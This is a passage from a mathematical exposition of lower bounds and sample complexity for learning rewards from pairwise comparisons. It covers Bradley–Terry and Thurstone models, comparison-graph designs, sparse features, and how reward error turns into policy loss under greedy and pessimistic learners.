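Now suppose the class of allowed parameters is {θ : Cθ = 0}, a subspace of dimension k. The recipe is to place the signs on a basis of that subspace instead of on the original coordinates. Take orthonormal vectors u₁, …, u_k that span it and define

θ_s = Δ(s₁u₁ + … + s_k u_k), with each s_j equal to +1 or −1.

Every member of the family satisfies the constraint because Cu_j = 0 for each j. Two members that differ in h signs are 2Δ√h apart, as in the ordinary hypercube, so Assouad's lemma and Fano's inequality apply with k in place of d. If the constraint is Cθ = b, the prover adds one fixed solution to every member. The same construction works for other linear restrictions, such as a reward that depends only on the state. If the subspace contains a direction in the null space of Σ, the prover must leave it out to obtain a rate, because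 including it would prove non-identifiability instead.

Some corners of the rotated cube may violate a limit on the size of the rewards, so that limit needs a separate check. Li and Xu cap the reward difference of every compared pair. With random signs, the terms in such a difference mostly cancel, and by Hoeffding's inequality, at most one sign vector in eight violates the cap at their choice of separation. They discard those vectors, which at worst halves the bound.

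Three devices for meeting a sum-to-zero constraint recur in published proofs. Rotating the coordinates is the recipe in its plain form. For three items, take u₁ = (1, −1, 0)/√2 and u₂ = (1, 1, −2)/√6. With Δ = 0.1 the family consists of

(0.112, −0.030, −0.082), (0.030, −0.112, 0.082)

and the negatives of these two vectors. There are two free signs, as many as the subspace has dimensions. Shah and colleagues rotate in this way, using the eigenvectors of Σ as the basis.

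A slack coordinate is a coordinate of θ that no feature uses. Give two real features the weights s₁Δ and s₂Δ, and set

θ = (s₁Δ, s₂Δ, −(s₁+s₂)Δ),

with a third feature that is zero for every action. The coordinates sum to zero and the third has no effect on any reward. In the problem where Zhu and colleagues show that maximum likelihood leads to a bad policy, the true parameter is (−1, 0.1, 0.9) and the third feature of all four actions is zero, so the 0.9 is there only to balance the sum. Their lower bound on the policy loss uses one slack coordinate per state.

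Using a slack coordinate is legitimate when error is measured by the data norm or the policy loss, but it is suspect in a bound on the Euclidean error of θ. Flipping s₁ also changes the slack coordinate, so the squared distance between the two members is 8Δ² instead of 4Δ², and half of it comes from a coordinate that affects neither the data nor the policy loss. If θ were required to be orthogonal to the null space, the slack coordinate would have to be zero, which would rule out this construction.

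The remaining device keeps every entry at +Δ or −Δ and uses only sign vectors that sum to zero. The simplest version groups the coordinates in pairs and gives each pair either (Δ, −Δ) or (−Δ, Δ). For four items this gives

(Δ, −Δ, Δ, −Δ), (Δ, −Δ, −Δ, Δ)

and their negatives. A cap on individual scores is easy to check, because every score has size Δ. The cost is that d items supply only d/2 free signs, although the subspace has d − 1 dimensions, so a bound proportional to the number of signs loses about a factor of two.

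A prover who uses Fano's inequality can instead take all strings with equally many pluses and minuses. For d = 100, the greedy selection from the previous section guarantees about 21,000 well-separated members instead of 268,000, so log M falls only from 12.5 to about 10. Assouad's lemma does not apply directly to this larger set, because flipping a single sign breaks the constraint.

### Cheap and costly directions

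Meeting the constraint doesn't make all the remaining directions equally easy to learn. Suppose a judge compares three items, 90% of the time item 1 with item 2 and 10% of the time item 2 with item 3. Then

Σ = [0.9 −0.9 0; −0.9 1.0 −0.1; 0 −0.1 0.1].

One eigenvalue is zero, and its eigenvector is the common shift. The other two sum to 2 and have a product of 0.27, so they are 1 ± √0.73, or about 1.85 and 0.15. The eigenvector for 1.85 is roughly (0.69, −0.73, 0.04), which is close to the difference between items 1 and 2. The eigenvector for 0.15 is roughly (0.44, 0.37, −0.82), which contrasts item 3 with the other two.

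The KL divergence turns the eigenvalues into sample sizes. Li and Xu, following Shah and colleagues, bound the divergence between the data from θ and from θ′ after n comparisons by

(n/8)·(θ − θ′)ᵀΣ(θ − θ′).

For a step of length t along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, this is nλt²/8. Both directions are identifiable, but detecting a step of the same length takes about 13 times as many comparisons along the second eigenvector as along the first. For scores near zero, maximum likelihood needs about 216 comparisons to reach a standard error of 0.1 along the first eigenvector and about 2,750 along the second.

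The table gives the approximate expected squared error of maximum likelihood after 1,000 comparisons, for scores near zero.

| Comparisons | Constraint on the scores | Squared Euclidean error | Squared data norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% 1–2, 10% 2–3 | Sum to zero | 0.030 | 0.008 |
| 90% 1–2, 10% 2–3 | Item 2 fixed at zero | 0.044 | 0.008 |
| 90% 1–2, 10% 2–3 | Item 3 fixed at zero | 0.084 | 0.008 |
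| 50% 1–2, 50% 2–3 | Sum to zero | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| A third on each of the three pairs | Sum to zero | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The first three rows use the same data and the same estimated reward differences. They differ only in the convention for writing the scores, yet the Euclidean error nearly triples. Two Euclidean bounds for the same comparisons are therefore comparable only if they use the same constraint. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) proves that the sum-to-zero constraint gives the smallest total variance among linear identifying constraints, and recommends it for that reason.

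The data norm is the same in every row because it weights each direction by how much the comparisons measure it. Li and Xu's lower bounds follow the same pattern. Once n is large enough, their bound on the squared Euclidean error is proportional to the sum of 1/λ over the permitted directions, divided by n. Their bound on the excess prediction loss is proportional to the number of directions divided by n, regardless of the eigenvalues.

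### Changing the basis

The same reward can be written in many feature bases. Let A be any invertible matrix, and replace each feature vector φ by φ′ = Aφ. The reward stays the same if the parameter becomes θ′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹θ, since

⟨θ′, φ′⟩ = θᵀA⁻¹Aφ = ⟨θ, φ⟩.

The feature differences become Ax, so the data covariance becomes Σ′ = AΣAᵀ. An error v in θ becomes v′ = (Aᵀ)⁻¹v, and its squared data norm is

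v′ᵀΣ′v′ = vᵀA⁻¹(AΣAᵀ)(Aᵀ)⁻¹v = vᵀΣv.

The preference probabilities are also unchanged, so any estimator in one basis can be converted into an estimator in the other that uses the same data and has the same error. The minimax risks are therefore equal, and a lower bound in the data norm for one basis also holds for the other.

This argument holds only if the class of allowed parameters changes along with the basis. A constraint Cθ = 0 becomes CAᵀθ′ = 0, and a ball ‖θ‖ ≤ B becomes an ellipsoid. If a theorem changes the features but still requires the new coordinates to sum to zero, it applies to a different set of rewards.

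The Euclidean error, by contrast, changes when the features are rescaled, even though the judge, the answers and the rewards stay the same. Let φ′ = cφ for a number c > 0. Then θ′ = θ/c, and every squared Euclidean error is divided by c². If the developers score accuracy and politeness from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, a lower bound of 0.01 on the squared error of θ becomes 0.000001. If they use a scale from 0 to 0.01, the bound becomes 100.

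Limits on the sizes of the features and the parameter don't fully solve this. Zhu and colleagues assume that every feature vector has length at most L and that θ has length at most B. Their upper bound depends on the product LB, which does not change under an overall rescaling. But someone proving a lower bound can still choose features that are tiny in one direction. Suppose the second feature differs by only ±0.01 in every comparison, and its weight is between −1 and 1. Estimating the weight with a standard error of 0.1 takes about four million comparisons. Yet setting the weight to zero would change the reward difference in each comparison by at most 0.01. The Euclidean bound is true, but errors in this weight hardly matter unless the policy will choose between responses that differ more in this feature.

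Replacing the features with fewer ones shrinks the set of rewards that the model can express. In *Ranking with Features*, Saha and Rajkumar (2018) study n items whose feature vectors are all combinations of α independent ones. They report that the number of pairs to compare falls from order n log n to order α log α. This saving comes from the assumption about the reward, and an invertible change of basis could not produce it.

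### When "the parameters cannot be identified" matters

An invertible change of basis maps the null space of Σ to the null space of Σ′, so it cannot make an unidentifiable θ identifiable. But it can make a Euclidean lower bound arbitrarily large, so a large Euclidean bound is not evidence that the parameters are unidentifiable. Finding two different parameters that give exactly the same data distribution would be evidence of that.

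The data may fully determine the reward even when they don't determine every weight. Suppose a developer includes the same feature twice. Only the sum θ₁ + θ₂ affects the reward, so no number of comparisons can determine the two weights separately, but every way of dividing the sum gives the same reward. The data need to determine only the reward difference between any two options that the policy might have to choose between. If z is the difference between the two options' feature vectors, the data determine the reward difference exactly when z is a linear combination of the compared differences x, or equivalently when z is orthogonal to the null space of Σ.

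The example with features (1,1) and (1,0) passes this test because the first feature is the same for both actions, but a careless measure can still make coverage look poor. Zhu and colleagues measure coverage by multiplying a feature vector by (Σ + λI)^(−1/2), for a small positive λ, and taking the length of the result. For (1,1) and λ = 0.01, this length is about 10, and it grows without limit as λ shrinks. Subtracting (1,0) from both feature vectors reduces it to below 1 without changing which action is best. Similarly, when a language model's responses to the same prompt are compared, any feature that depends only on the prompt cancels.

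A null direction does harm when the policy must choose between kinds of output that the judges never compared. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that a learned reward model supports meaningful comparisons only between items or features connected by similar comparisons in the training data. If judges compare poems only with poems and essays only with essays, a feature that marks poems lies in the null space, and the data don't determine its weight. A policy that can answer a prompt with either form needs that weight. Judges would have to compare some poems with essays to determine it, because more comparisons within each form add no information about it.

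In some models, even comparing new pairs doesn't help identify the reward. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models the log-odds of each answer as the reward difference times a nonnegative attention multiplier, plus a default that pushes the judge towards one option. If both the multiplier and the default can vary freely from pair to pair, every reward fits every set of preference probabilities. For example, a judge who picks A over B 73% of the time has log-odds of about 1 in favour of A. A reward that rates B higher by 5 still fits, with a multiplier of 1 and a default of 6 towards A. If all the defaults are zero, a reward fits as long as it ranks each compared pair the way most answers do. Removing this ambiguity requires an assumption or another kind of data that separates reward from attention and defaults, because a richer feature basis or a larger sample leaves it in place.

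## Comparing items in pairs: the bound on reward estimation

Shah and colleagues worked out, up to constant factors, how accurately any method can estimate the scores of d items from a judge's n pairwise comparisons. Their proof combines a packing, a basis that satisfies the sum-to-zero constraint, and Fano's inequality.

The experimenter chooses the pairs in advance. The items' scores w sum to zero, and none exceeds B in absolute value. The judge prefers item i to item j with probability F(wᵢ − wⱼ), where F is a known increasing function with F(−t) = 1 − F(t). If F is the logistic function, this is the Bradley–Terry model; if F is the cumulative normal distribution, it is the Thurstone model, in which the judge perceives the difference between two scores with Gaussian noise. The original theorem also divides the score differences by a noise level, which we can set to 1.

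With one score per item, the data covariance Σ describes the comparison graph, which joins two items if the judge compares them. For any vector v,

vᵀΣv = the sum over pairs of (the pair's share of the comparisons) × (vᵢ − vⱼ)².

Graph theorists call this matrix the Laplacian. If the graph is connected, one eigenvalue is zero and the other d − 1 are positive. In increasing order, the positive eigenvalues are λ₂, …, λ_d, with eigenvectors u₂, …, u_d. The eigenvalues always add up to 2.

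### Building the hard instances

The proof starts from the set of about e^(0.3d) binary vectors mentioned earlier. Each vector z has d entries, the first of which is always 0, and any two vectors differ in at least 0.01d entries. For ten items, the set contains 19 vectors.

Each binary vector then becomes a vector of scores:

w = (δ/√d)·(z₂u₂/√λ₂ + … + z_d u_d/√λ_d).

The proof sets the first entry of z to zero because it would only shift all scores by the same amount, which can't be detected from comparisons. The remaining eigenvectors are orthogonal to (1, …, 1), so every w in the family sums to zero.

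Dividing by √λᵢ makes steps in all directions equally hard to detect. In the earlier example, where 90% of comparisons were between items 1 and 2 and 10% between items 2 and 3, the eigenvalues were about 1.85 and 0.15. The step along the poorly measured direction is therefore 3.6 times as long as the other, but both have the same data norm. The squared data norm of the difference between two members of the family is δ²/d times the number of places in which their binary vectors differ, and it lies between 0.01δ² and δ².

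The scores must also stay within the limit B. No entry of w can exceed the vector's length, which is at most δ·√(T/d), where T = 1/λ₂ + … + 1/λ_d. With the δ that the proof chooses below, every member fits if

n ≥ 0.01·T/(ζB²),

where ζ is a constant that depends on F and B. For ten items with all pairs compared equally often, T is 40.5, and a single comparison is enough when B = 1. For 100 items in a chain, where the judge compares only neighbours, T is about 165,000 and the condition requires about 700 comparisons.

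### The constant ζ

Suppose the judge prefers the first item of a pair with probability p under one member of the family and q under another. The KL divergence of that comparison is at most

(p − q)²/(q(1 − q)).

The numerator is small because p − q is at most the steepest slope of F times the change in the score difference. The denominator can't be too small, because two scores within the limit differ by at most 2B. Shah and colleagues combine these facts into

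KL ≤ n·ζ·(squared data norm of w − w′), with ζ = max F′ / (F(2B)(1 − F(2B))).

For the Bradley–Terry model with B = 1, this formula gives ζ = 2.38, although the paper prints 1.43. The formula should also square the slope, which would reduce ζ to 0.60. The value 2.38 is still valid because the proof needs only an upper bound on the divergence, but it weakens the result.

The proof now sets δ² = 0.01·d/(nζ), so the divergence between any two members is at most 0.01d, while log M is about 0.3d. By Fano's inequality, a learner with ten items guesses the wrong member at least 73% of the time. The expected squared error in the data norm is therefore at least a constant times

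d/(ζn).

For nine or fewer items, the proof uses a family of three vectors instead, and the result is the same up to constants.

The printed lower bound shrinks as B grows, because ζ grows roughly as e^(2B). The shrinkage comes from the inequality used to bound the divergence, since a larger B only adds problems to the class and can't make the worst case easier. For the Bradley–Terry model, Li and Xu's bound on the divergence avoids this shrinkage by replacing ζ with ⅛ for every B.

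### Why the scores need a limit

To prove that the worst-case error is infinite without a limit on the scores, Shah and colleagues consider the event that the higher-scoring item wins every comparison. This event has probability at least 2⁻ⁿ for any w. When it happens, the data are consistent with w and with every larger multiple of w, so any estimate can be arbitrarily far from the truth. The event is close to certain when the scores are large, so the problem isn't limited to unlikely data sets.

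The same difficulty remains under a finite limit, but it is milder. For one pair compared n times under the Bradley–Terry model, the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate of the score difference is about 4/n when the scores are equal. It rises to 9.5/n when the difference is 2, 57/n when it is 4, and 22,000/n when it is 10.

The matching upper bound for maximum likelihood therefore depends on B too. It is a constant times (ζ²/γ²)·d/n, where γ is the smallest curvature of −log F over the allowed score differences. A smaller γ loosens the bound because small fluctuations in the answers move the estimate further when the likelihood is flatter. For the Bradley–Terry model with B = 1, the paper's formula gives γ = 0.105, not the printed 0.25.

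The upper and lower bounds scale the same way with d and n, but their ratio includes a factor of ζ³/γ², which is about 1,200 at B = 1 and nine million at B = 2. The claim that maximum likelihood is optimal up to constants therefore assumes that B is fixed, and the constants include this factor.

### What the printed constants amount to

This example has d = 10 items, n = 1,000 comparisons and B = 1. When the scores are close together, each comparison carries information xxᵀ/4 about w, so the expected squared error of maximum likelihood in the data norm is about 4(d − 1)/n = 0.036. The table compares this error with three lower bounds.

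| Calculation | Squared error in the data norm |
|---|---|
| Proof's own constants, ζ = 2.38 | 0.00000015 |
| Same proof, with ⅛ in place of ζ | 0.0000029 |
| Assouad's lemma on the same eigenvectors | 0.0027 |
| Maximum likelihood, large-sample approximation | 0.036 |

The proof's own constants give a bound about 230,000 times smaller than the error of maximum likelihood. If we solve that bound for n, reaching a squared error of 0.036 takes at least 0.004 comparisons. It can't tell anyone how many comparisons to buy, only that the number must grow in proportion to d. (The first two rows use the paper's version of Fano's inequality, which has a factor of ½ where the nearest-member argument gives ¼.)

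Most of the gap comes from the proof, which allows members of the packing to differ in as few as 1% of places and makes them far harder to tell apart than Fano's inequality requires. Assouad's lemma avoids both losses. With a sign on each of the d − 1 eigenvectors, scaled as before, the earlier calculation for separate pairs still applies. It gives a lower bound of 0.296·(d − 1)/n, within a factor of 14 of what maximum likelihood achieves.

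### Euclidean error and the comparison graph

Shah and colleagues prove that the squared Euclidean error, which is the sum of the squared errors in the individual scores, is at least of order d²/n, whichever pairs the experimenter chooses. Each of the n comparisons involves two of the d items, so the average item takes part in 2n/d comparisons. The estimate of its score then has a variance of order d/n, and summing over the d items gives d²/n.

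The formal proof uses the same binary vectors but doesn't divide by √λᵢ. The eigenvalues add up to 2 however the experimenter spreads the comparisons, so their average is about 2/d. The proof matches the coordinates where the binary vectors differ most often to the smallest eigenvalues, which keeps the average divergence low.

Whether a design achieves d²/n depends on the graph. For comparisons spread evenly over the graph's edges, Shah and colleagues show that three designs do:

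- the complete graph, in which the judge compares every pair;
- the star, in which the judge compares one central item with each of the others;
- an expander, a sparse graph with no bottlenecks.

The expander achieves this with a number of distinct pairs proportional to d, whereas the complete graph has 4,950 pairs for 100 items.

The error bounds are larger for paths, cycles and barbells. A barbell is two groups in which the judge compares every pair, linked by a single pair. For all three graphs, the lower bound is of order d³/n and the upper bound for maximum likelihood is of order d⁴/n. On a path, the estimated difference between two distant items is a sum of many noisy differences between neighbours. On a barbell, the offset between the groups can only be estimated from one rarely compared pair, and an error in that offset affects every score.

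The table shows how many comparisons maximum likelihood needs for a root-mean-square error of 0.1 per item. The figures use the large-sample approximation 4T/n for the squared Euclidean error and assume the scores are close together.

| Graph | 10 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1,620 | 19,600 |
| Star | 2,920 | 38,800 |
| Barbell | 4,120 | 274,000 |
| Cycle | 3,300 | 333,000 |
| Path | 5,940 | 660,000 |

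With ten items, the path needs under four times as many comparisons as the complete graph, but with 100 items it needs 34 times as many.

The barbell needs so many comparisons partly because they are spread evenly across its pairs. With 100 items, the linking pair gets one comparison in 2,451. If the experimenter gives it a tenth of the total, the number of comparisons needed falls from 274,000 to about 33,000. Someone who collects preferences in separate batches can therefore need far fewer comparisons by repeating the few that link the batches.

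Shah and colleagues conjecture that the minimax squared Euclidean error is of order T/n for every graph. They prove this for a judge who reports a noisy numerical difference instead of a winner. For ordinary comparisons, their lower and upper bounds differ on some graphs, such as a square grid of items, where the bounds are d²/n and d³/n. In *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee and Courtade improve the lower bounds and confirm one direction of the conjecture.

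If each compared pair is a resistor whose conductance is the pair's share of the comparisons, T is also the sum of the effective resistances between all pairs of items, divided by d. *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* gives an algorithm whose error scales with graph resistance, and a lower bound that matches that error up to factors that depend on the confidence level and on how unequal the items are. *Minimax Rate for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons in the BTL Model* determines the minimax rate up to a constant factor when the judge compares each neighbouring pair many times, and shows that a weighted least-squares method achieves it.

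### Simulations and experiments with graphs

Shah and colleagues checked these predictions on artificial data from the Thurstone model. They drew comparisons at random from all pairs, varying the number of items from 8 to 64 and the number of comparisons from 128 to 8,192. After they multiplied the squared Euclidean error by n/d², the curves for different numbers of items converged, as predicted.

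They then compared graphs, using six ways of generating the true scores. Four of these were modeled on the hard instances from the proof, each tailored to one graph. The complete graph and the star had the lowest errors and the path and barbell the highest, even when the scores were modeled on the hard instances for the complete graph or the star. For those two graphs, the error was between 0 and 9 times d²/n, so the rate was a far better guide to the error than the constants in the proof.

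They also recruited 140 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, for each of three experiments. The workers compared the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs or the distances between cities. Each worker compared pairs from one of five graphs. The complete graph generally gave the lowest error and the path the highest. Real workers don't follow the Thurstone model exactly, and the authors warn that this can change the results.

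### Choosing the best of several items

A judge could instead see m items and pick the best. Shah and colleagues prove that for fixed m, this changes the best achievable errors only by constant factors, so they remain of order d/n in the squared data norm and d²/n in squared Euclidean distance.

We can calculate the gain for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry by making the probability of choosing an item proportional to the exponential of its score. When the scores are close together and the experimenter uses all groups of m items equally often, the squared Euclidean error of maximum likelihood is about

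(m/(m − 1))·(d − 1)²/n.

The first factor is 2 for pairs, 1.33 for groups of four and 1.17 for groups of seven. Choosing from seven items instead of two therefore reduces the number of judgements by about 42%, and even very large groups can't reduce it by more than half. But the judge has to read more for each answer. The calculation also assumes that people choose among seven items as reliably as the model predicts, whereas Shah and colleagues expect the noise to increase with the number of options.

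### Comparisons or numerical ratings

Error scales the same way with ratings as with comparisons, even though a rating is a number and a comparison gives at most one bit. If judges rate each of d items n/d times, and each rating has noise variance v, the average for each item has variance v·d/n, so the expected total squared error is v·d²/n.

Both the 2015 and journal versions of the paper by Shah and colleagues give this total as d/n, and do the same for the corresponding error from comparisons. But d/n is the error per item, and it conflicts with their own lower bound of d²/n for the total. Both formulas are missing the same factor of d, so the choice between ratings and comparisons still depends on the noise and the range of scores, not on d or n, as the paper concludes.

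They leave the exact threshold open, but it is easy to calculate for a large number of items with similar scores. Under the Thurstone model, with all pairs compared equally often, the squared error from comparisons is about 0.785d²/n times the noise variance of a comparison. Comparisons are therefore better if their noise variance is less than about 1.27v. If people compared two items by silently rating each and subtracting, the noise variance would be 2v, and ratings would be better.

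Shah and colleagues ran seven tasks on Mechanical Turk with 100 workers each, and assigned each worker to give either ratings or comparisons. They then converted the ratings into comparisons and counted the wrong answers. For circle areas, 6% of direct comparisons were wrong, against 17% of converted ratings. For the pitch of piano notes, the figures were 20% and 29%. Two tasks had no correct answers, so for those they measured disagreement between workers instead. Direct comparisons did better in every task except rating advertising tag-lines, where the disagreement rate was 44% for direct comparisons and 42% for converted ratings. Workers also finished the comparison version faster in every task.

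These results suggest that a comparison is usually less noisy than the difference of two ratings, but a noise variance below 1.27v is a stricter condition. A more direct test estimated the scores from the answers of five workers at a time. Comparisons gave about half the squared error of ratings for distances between cities (0.168 against 0.330 per item). Their advantage was smaller for piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), and the two methods were about equal for counting spelling mistakes.

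### When items share features

With general features, d − 1 becomes r, the rank of Σ, which is the number of directions the comparisons can measure. The Assouad calculation is otherwise unchanged, so the squared error in the data norm is at least 0.296·r/n, as long as the hard instances fit within the allowed range. The lower bound for ten thousand responses with 50 features is therefore no larger than the bound for 51 unrelated items.

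Saha and Rajkumar prove a lower bound on the relative error in the item scores instead. A matrix R, with one row per item, contains the coefficients that express each item's features in terms of those of the α independent items. In their design, each item has c comparison partners on average, chosen at random, and the judge compares each chosen pair K times. If no score exceeds b in size, the worst-case relative error is at least

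√λ_min / (16b·λ_max·√(448·cK·e^(2(b+1)))),

where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of RᵀR. (The theorem prints the limits on the scores the wrong way round, but the accompanying upper bound has them in the right order.)

The bound can depend on α even though α doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose the d items are of α kinds, with d/α identical copies of each. Every eigenvalue of RᵀR is then d/α, and the total number of comparisons is n = dcK/2. The bound becomes a constant times √(α/n), so for the same n, 500 items of ten kinds have the same lower bound as ten unrelated items. If the features of the items combine less evenly, λ_max can be much larger than λ_min, and the bound becomes weaker.

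The constant is again tiny. For ten unrelated items, 1,000 comparisons and b = 1, the lower bound on relative error is 0.003%, whereas the relative error of maximum likelihood is at least 13% by the large-sample approximation. The theorem therefore supports the claim about scaling better than it supports any particular estimate of how many comparisons are needed.

Saha and Rajkumar ran simulations with items built from ten independent ones. The number of comparisons their algorithm needed hardly changed as they increased the number of items from 20 to 500, while the three rival methods needed more and more.

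### When only a few features matter

A reward might depend on only k of the d features, without anyone knowing which ones. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, show that the minimax squared error in the data norm is then of order

k·log(d/k)/n

instead of d/n. With 100 features of which five matter, k·log(d/k) is about 15.

The logarithm appears because the learner must find the relevant features. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, so that Σ is the identity matrix. Consider parameters with k entries equal to Δ and the rest zero. The prover can choose a family of them in which any two differ in at least k/2 places, with log M of order k·log(d/k). Two members differ in at most 2k places, so their divergence after n comparisons is at most nkΔ²/4. By Fano's inequality, the learner often guesses wrong if Δ² is a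 small enough multiple of log(d/k)/n. The resulting squared error is of order kΔ².

Shah and colleagues' rotation onto the eigenvectors of Σ doesn't help here, because a rotated sparse vector usually isn't sparse. If the features are strongly correlated, two sparse parameters can also be far apart in Euclidean distance but close in the data norm. The step to check in a sparse lower bound is therefore how the proof keeps its instances both sparse and well separated. Yao and colleagues state their sparse bound for k up to an eighth of the rank of Σ, and the minimum sample size grows as the smallest positive eigenvalue of Σ shrinks.

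The matching upper bound comes from maximum likelihood restricted to parameters with at most k nonzero entries. Computing this estimator generally requires searching every set of k features, which is impractical for large d. A practical alternative adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. Its squared error is of order √(k·log d/n) in general, and of order k·log d/n if Σ doesn't shrink nearly sparse vectors too much.

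Yao and colleagues also tried the penalty on reward models for language models. They froze Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model with 2,048 features in its second-to-last layer, and trained only a final layer on human preferences. The penalty improved test accuracy by at least 3%. When they trained the whole network, the gain was 0.9%.

With 800 comparisons from one dataset, about 4.5% of the learned weights were nonzero. If the true reward were that sparse, k·log(d/k) would be about 285, compared with 2,048 for d. But with 3,200 comparisons, 7.5% were nonzero. The researchers weakened the penalty as the sample grew, so these percentages partly reflect the penalty and don't establish how sparse people's preferences are. The penalty improved accuracy, but it could do that by reducing overfitting even if the true reward isn't sparse.

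Sparsity also depends on the feature basis. An invertible change of basis can turn a parameter with five nonzero weights into one with 2,048. The smaller bound therefore applies only if someone has reason to believe the reward is sparse in the features used.

### Weaker assumptions about the judge

All of these bounds assume that F is known. A weaker assumption is strong stochastic transitivity, under which, if A is better than B, A is at least as likely as B to beat any third item. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models both have this property, so assuming only the property allows a larger class of possible judges, and estimation cannot become easier.

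Suppose the judge prefers A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, but never compares A with C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge would prefer A to C 69% of the time. Under strong stochastic transitivity, any probability from 60% to 100% is possible, and more comparisons of the same two pairs won't narrow the range. A connected graph is thus enough to identify the scores in the Bradley–Terry model, but not all the preference probabilities in the larger class. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (Pananjady, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies how to estimate these probabilities when the judge compares only a fixed set of pairs.

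An experimenter can also test whether the data fit a model with a known F. Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, measure how far a judge's preference probabilities are from the nearest such model, and derive the smallest distance that a test can reliably detect. If the judge compares every pair of d items k times, this distance is of order 1/√(dk). For 100 items and 25 comparisons of each pair, 1/√(dk) is 0.02. If the judge compares only some of the pairs, their upper and lower bounds on this distance depend on which pairs those are.

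## From an error in the reward to a loss in the policy

The bounds so far limit how accurately a learner can recover the rewards of options that judges compared. A policy chooses among all the options open to it, including some that hardly appear in the data. A reward model can therefore be accurate on the data and still lead to bad choices.

Let r(π) be the average true reward of a policy π and r̂(π) its average learned reward. Let π* be the best policy, and let π̂ be the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest learned reward in every state. Its loss splits into three parts:

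r(π*) − r(π̂) = [r(π*) − r̂(π*)] + [r̂(π*) − r̂(π̂)] + [r̂(π̂) − r(π̂)].

The middle bracket is never positive, because π̂ maximises the learned reward. The learner therefore loses value only if it underrates the best policy or overrates π̂. Overrating is the greater danger, because maximising the learned reward favours actions whose learned rewards are too high.

For a linear reward, let v be the error in θ and let z be the average of φ(s, π*(s)) over the states. The error in the best policy's value is ⟨v,z⟩, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

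|⟨v,z⟩| ≤ √(vᵀΣv) · √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z).

The first factor is the data norm of the error. The second is the coverage coefficient Λ, which converts an error on the data into an error in the value of the best policy. A large Λ means poor coverage. Suppose the best response has a feature that no other response has, and judges compare it with a reference response whose features are all zero in 1% of the data. Then Λ = 1/√0.01 = 10, and a data-norm error of 0.03 can correspond to an error of 0.3 in that response's reward.

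Other papers define coverage through probabilities. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) uses the largest ratio of a response's probability under the best policy to its probability under the policy that generated the data. If the best policy always gives a response that the data-generating policy gives 1% of the time, this ratio is 100. The ratio corresponds to Λ², so it usually appears under a square root.

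### One misleading answer

Zhu and colleagues show in their Theorem 3.9 how the greedy policy can fail. Their example has one state, four actions and the true parameter θ = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). The judge makes n comparisons, of which n − 1 are between a₁ and a₂ and one is between a₂ and a₃. The table shows what happens when n = 10,000 and the judge gets the comparison between a₂ and a₃ wrong.

| Action | Features | True reward | Learned reward | Pessimistic reward |
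|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 | −3.54 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 | −3.64 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The first two actions share their first feature, so comparing them gives no direct information about θ₁. Only the comparison of a₂ with a₃ does. If the judge wrongly prefers a₂, which happens with probability σ(−1), or 27%, the likelihood keeps rising with θ₁, and maximum likelihood makes θ₁ as large as the class allows. Here θ can have length at most 2, so the estimate of θ₁ is about 1.36 instead of −1. The greedy policy then picks a₁ and loses 1. The data-norm error is only about 0.03, because the error in θ₁ affects one comparison in 10,000.

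Zhu and colleagues state that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, but their printed proof assumes n above 500. The proof uses the large sample to show that the estimate of θ₂ is below 0.5 at least half the time, then multiplies 0.26 by 0.5 to bound the expected loss.

The theorem still holds for every n above 1, as a short argument shows. If the estimate of θ₁ is positive, a₁ has a higher learned reward than a₄, and a₂ has a higher one than a₃, whatever the estimate of θ₂. The greedy policy then loses at least 1. After a misleading answer, the estimate of θ₁ is positive unless the estimate of θ₂ is so large that the length limit prevents it. Solving the constrained maximisation shows that this exception occurs only if a₁ wins at least 1 + 0.804(n − 1) of its n − 1 comparisons. That is impossible for n up to 6 and has a probability of at most 2.1% for larger n. The expected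 loss is therefore at least 0.269 × 0.979 × 1, or 0.26.

The learner can be misled "however large the sample" because the example includes only one comparison between a₂ and a₃, so that pair's share of the data shrinks as n grows. If the pair made up 1% of 10,000 comparisons, most of its 100 answers would have to be wrong to mislead the learner, which would happen in fewer than one data set in 100,000. The example shows that the total number of comparisons can be a poor guide to the quality of the policy, but not that maximum likelihood fails when every relevant pair gets a fixed share of a growing data set.

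### Pessimism

A pessimistic learner reduces each policy's learned reward by an allowance for how wrong it might be. Zhu and colleagues take all the parameters within a data-norm distance f of the maximum likelihood estimate, choosing f so that this set contains the true θ with probability at least 1 − δ. They then pick the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable parameter in the set. Ignoring the outer limits on θ, a policy with average feature vector z gets the value

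r̂(π) − f·√(zᵀΣ⁻¹z).

The last column of the table uses f = 5/√n, which is 0.05. The allowance for a₄ is also about 0.05, because nearly all the comparisons measure θ₂. For a₁ and a₂ it stays at about 5 as n grows, because only one comparison measures θ₁. a₃ needs no allowance, since its reward is zero by definition. With fewer than about 2,500 comparisons, the allowance for a₄ would exceed its reward of 0.1, and the pessimistic learner would pick a₃ and lose 0.1.

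When the set contains the true parameter, the learner cannot overrate the policy it picks. Only the error in the best policy's value remains, so the loss is at most 2fΛ, which is a constant times

Λ·√((d + log(1/δ))/n).

The constant grows exponentially with the limit on the size of the rewards, as in the upper bound by Shah and colleagues.

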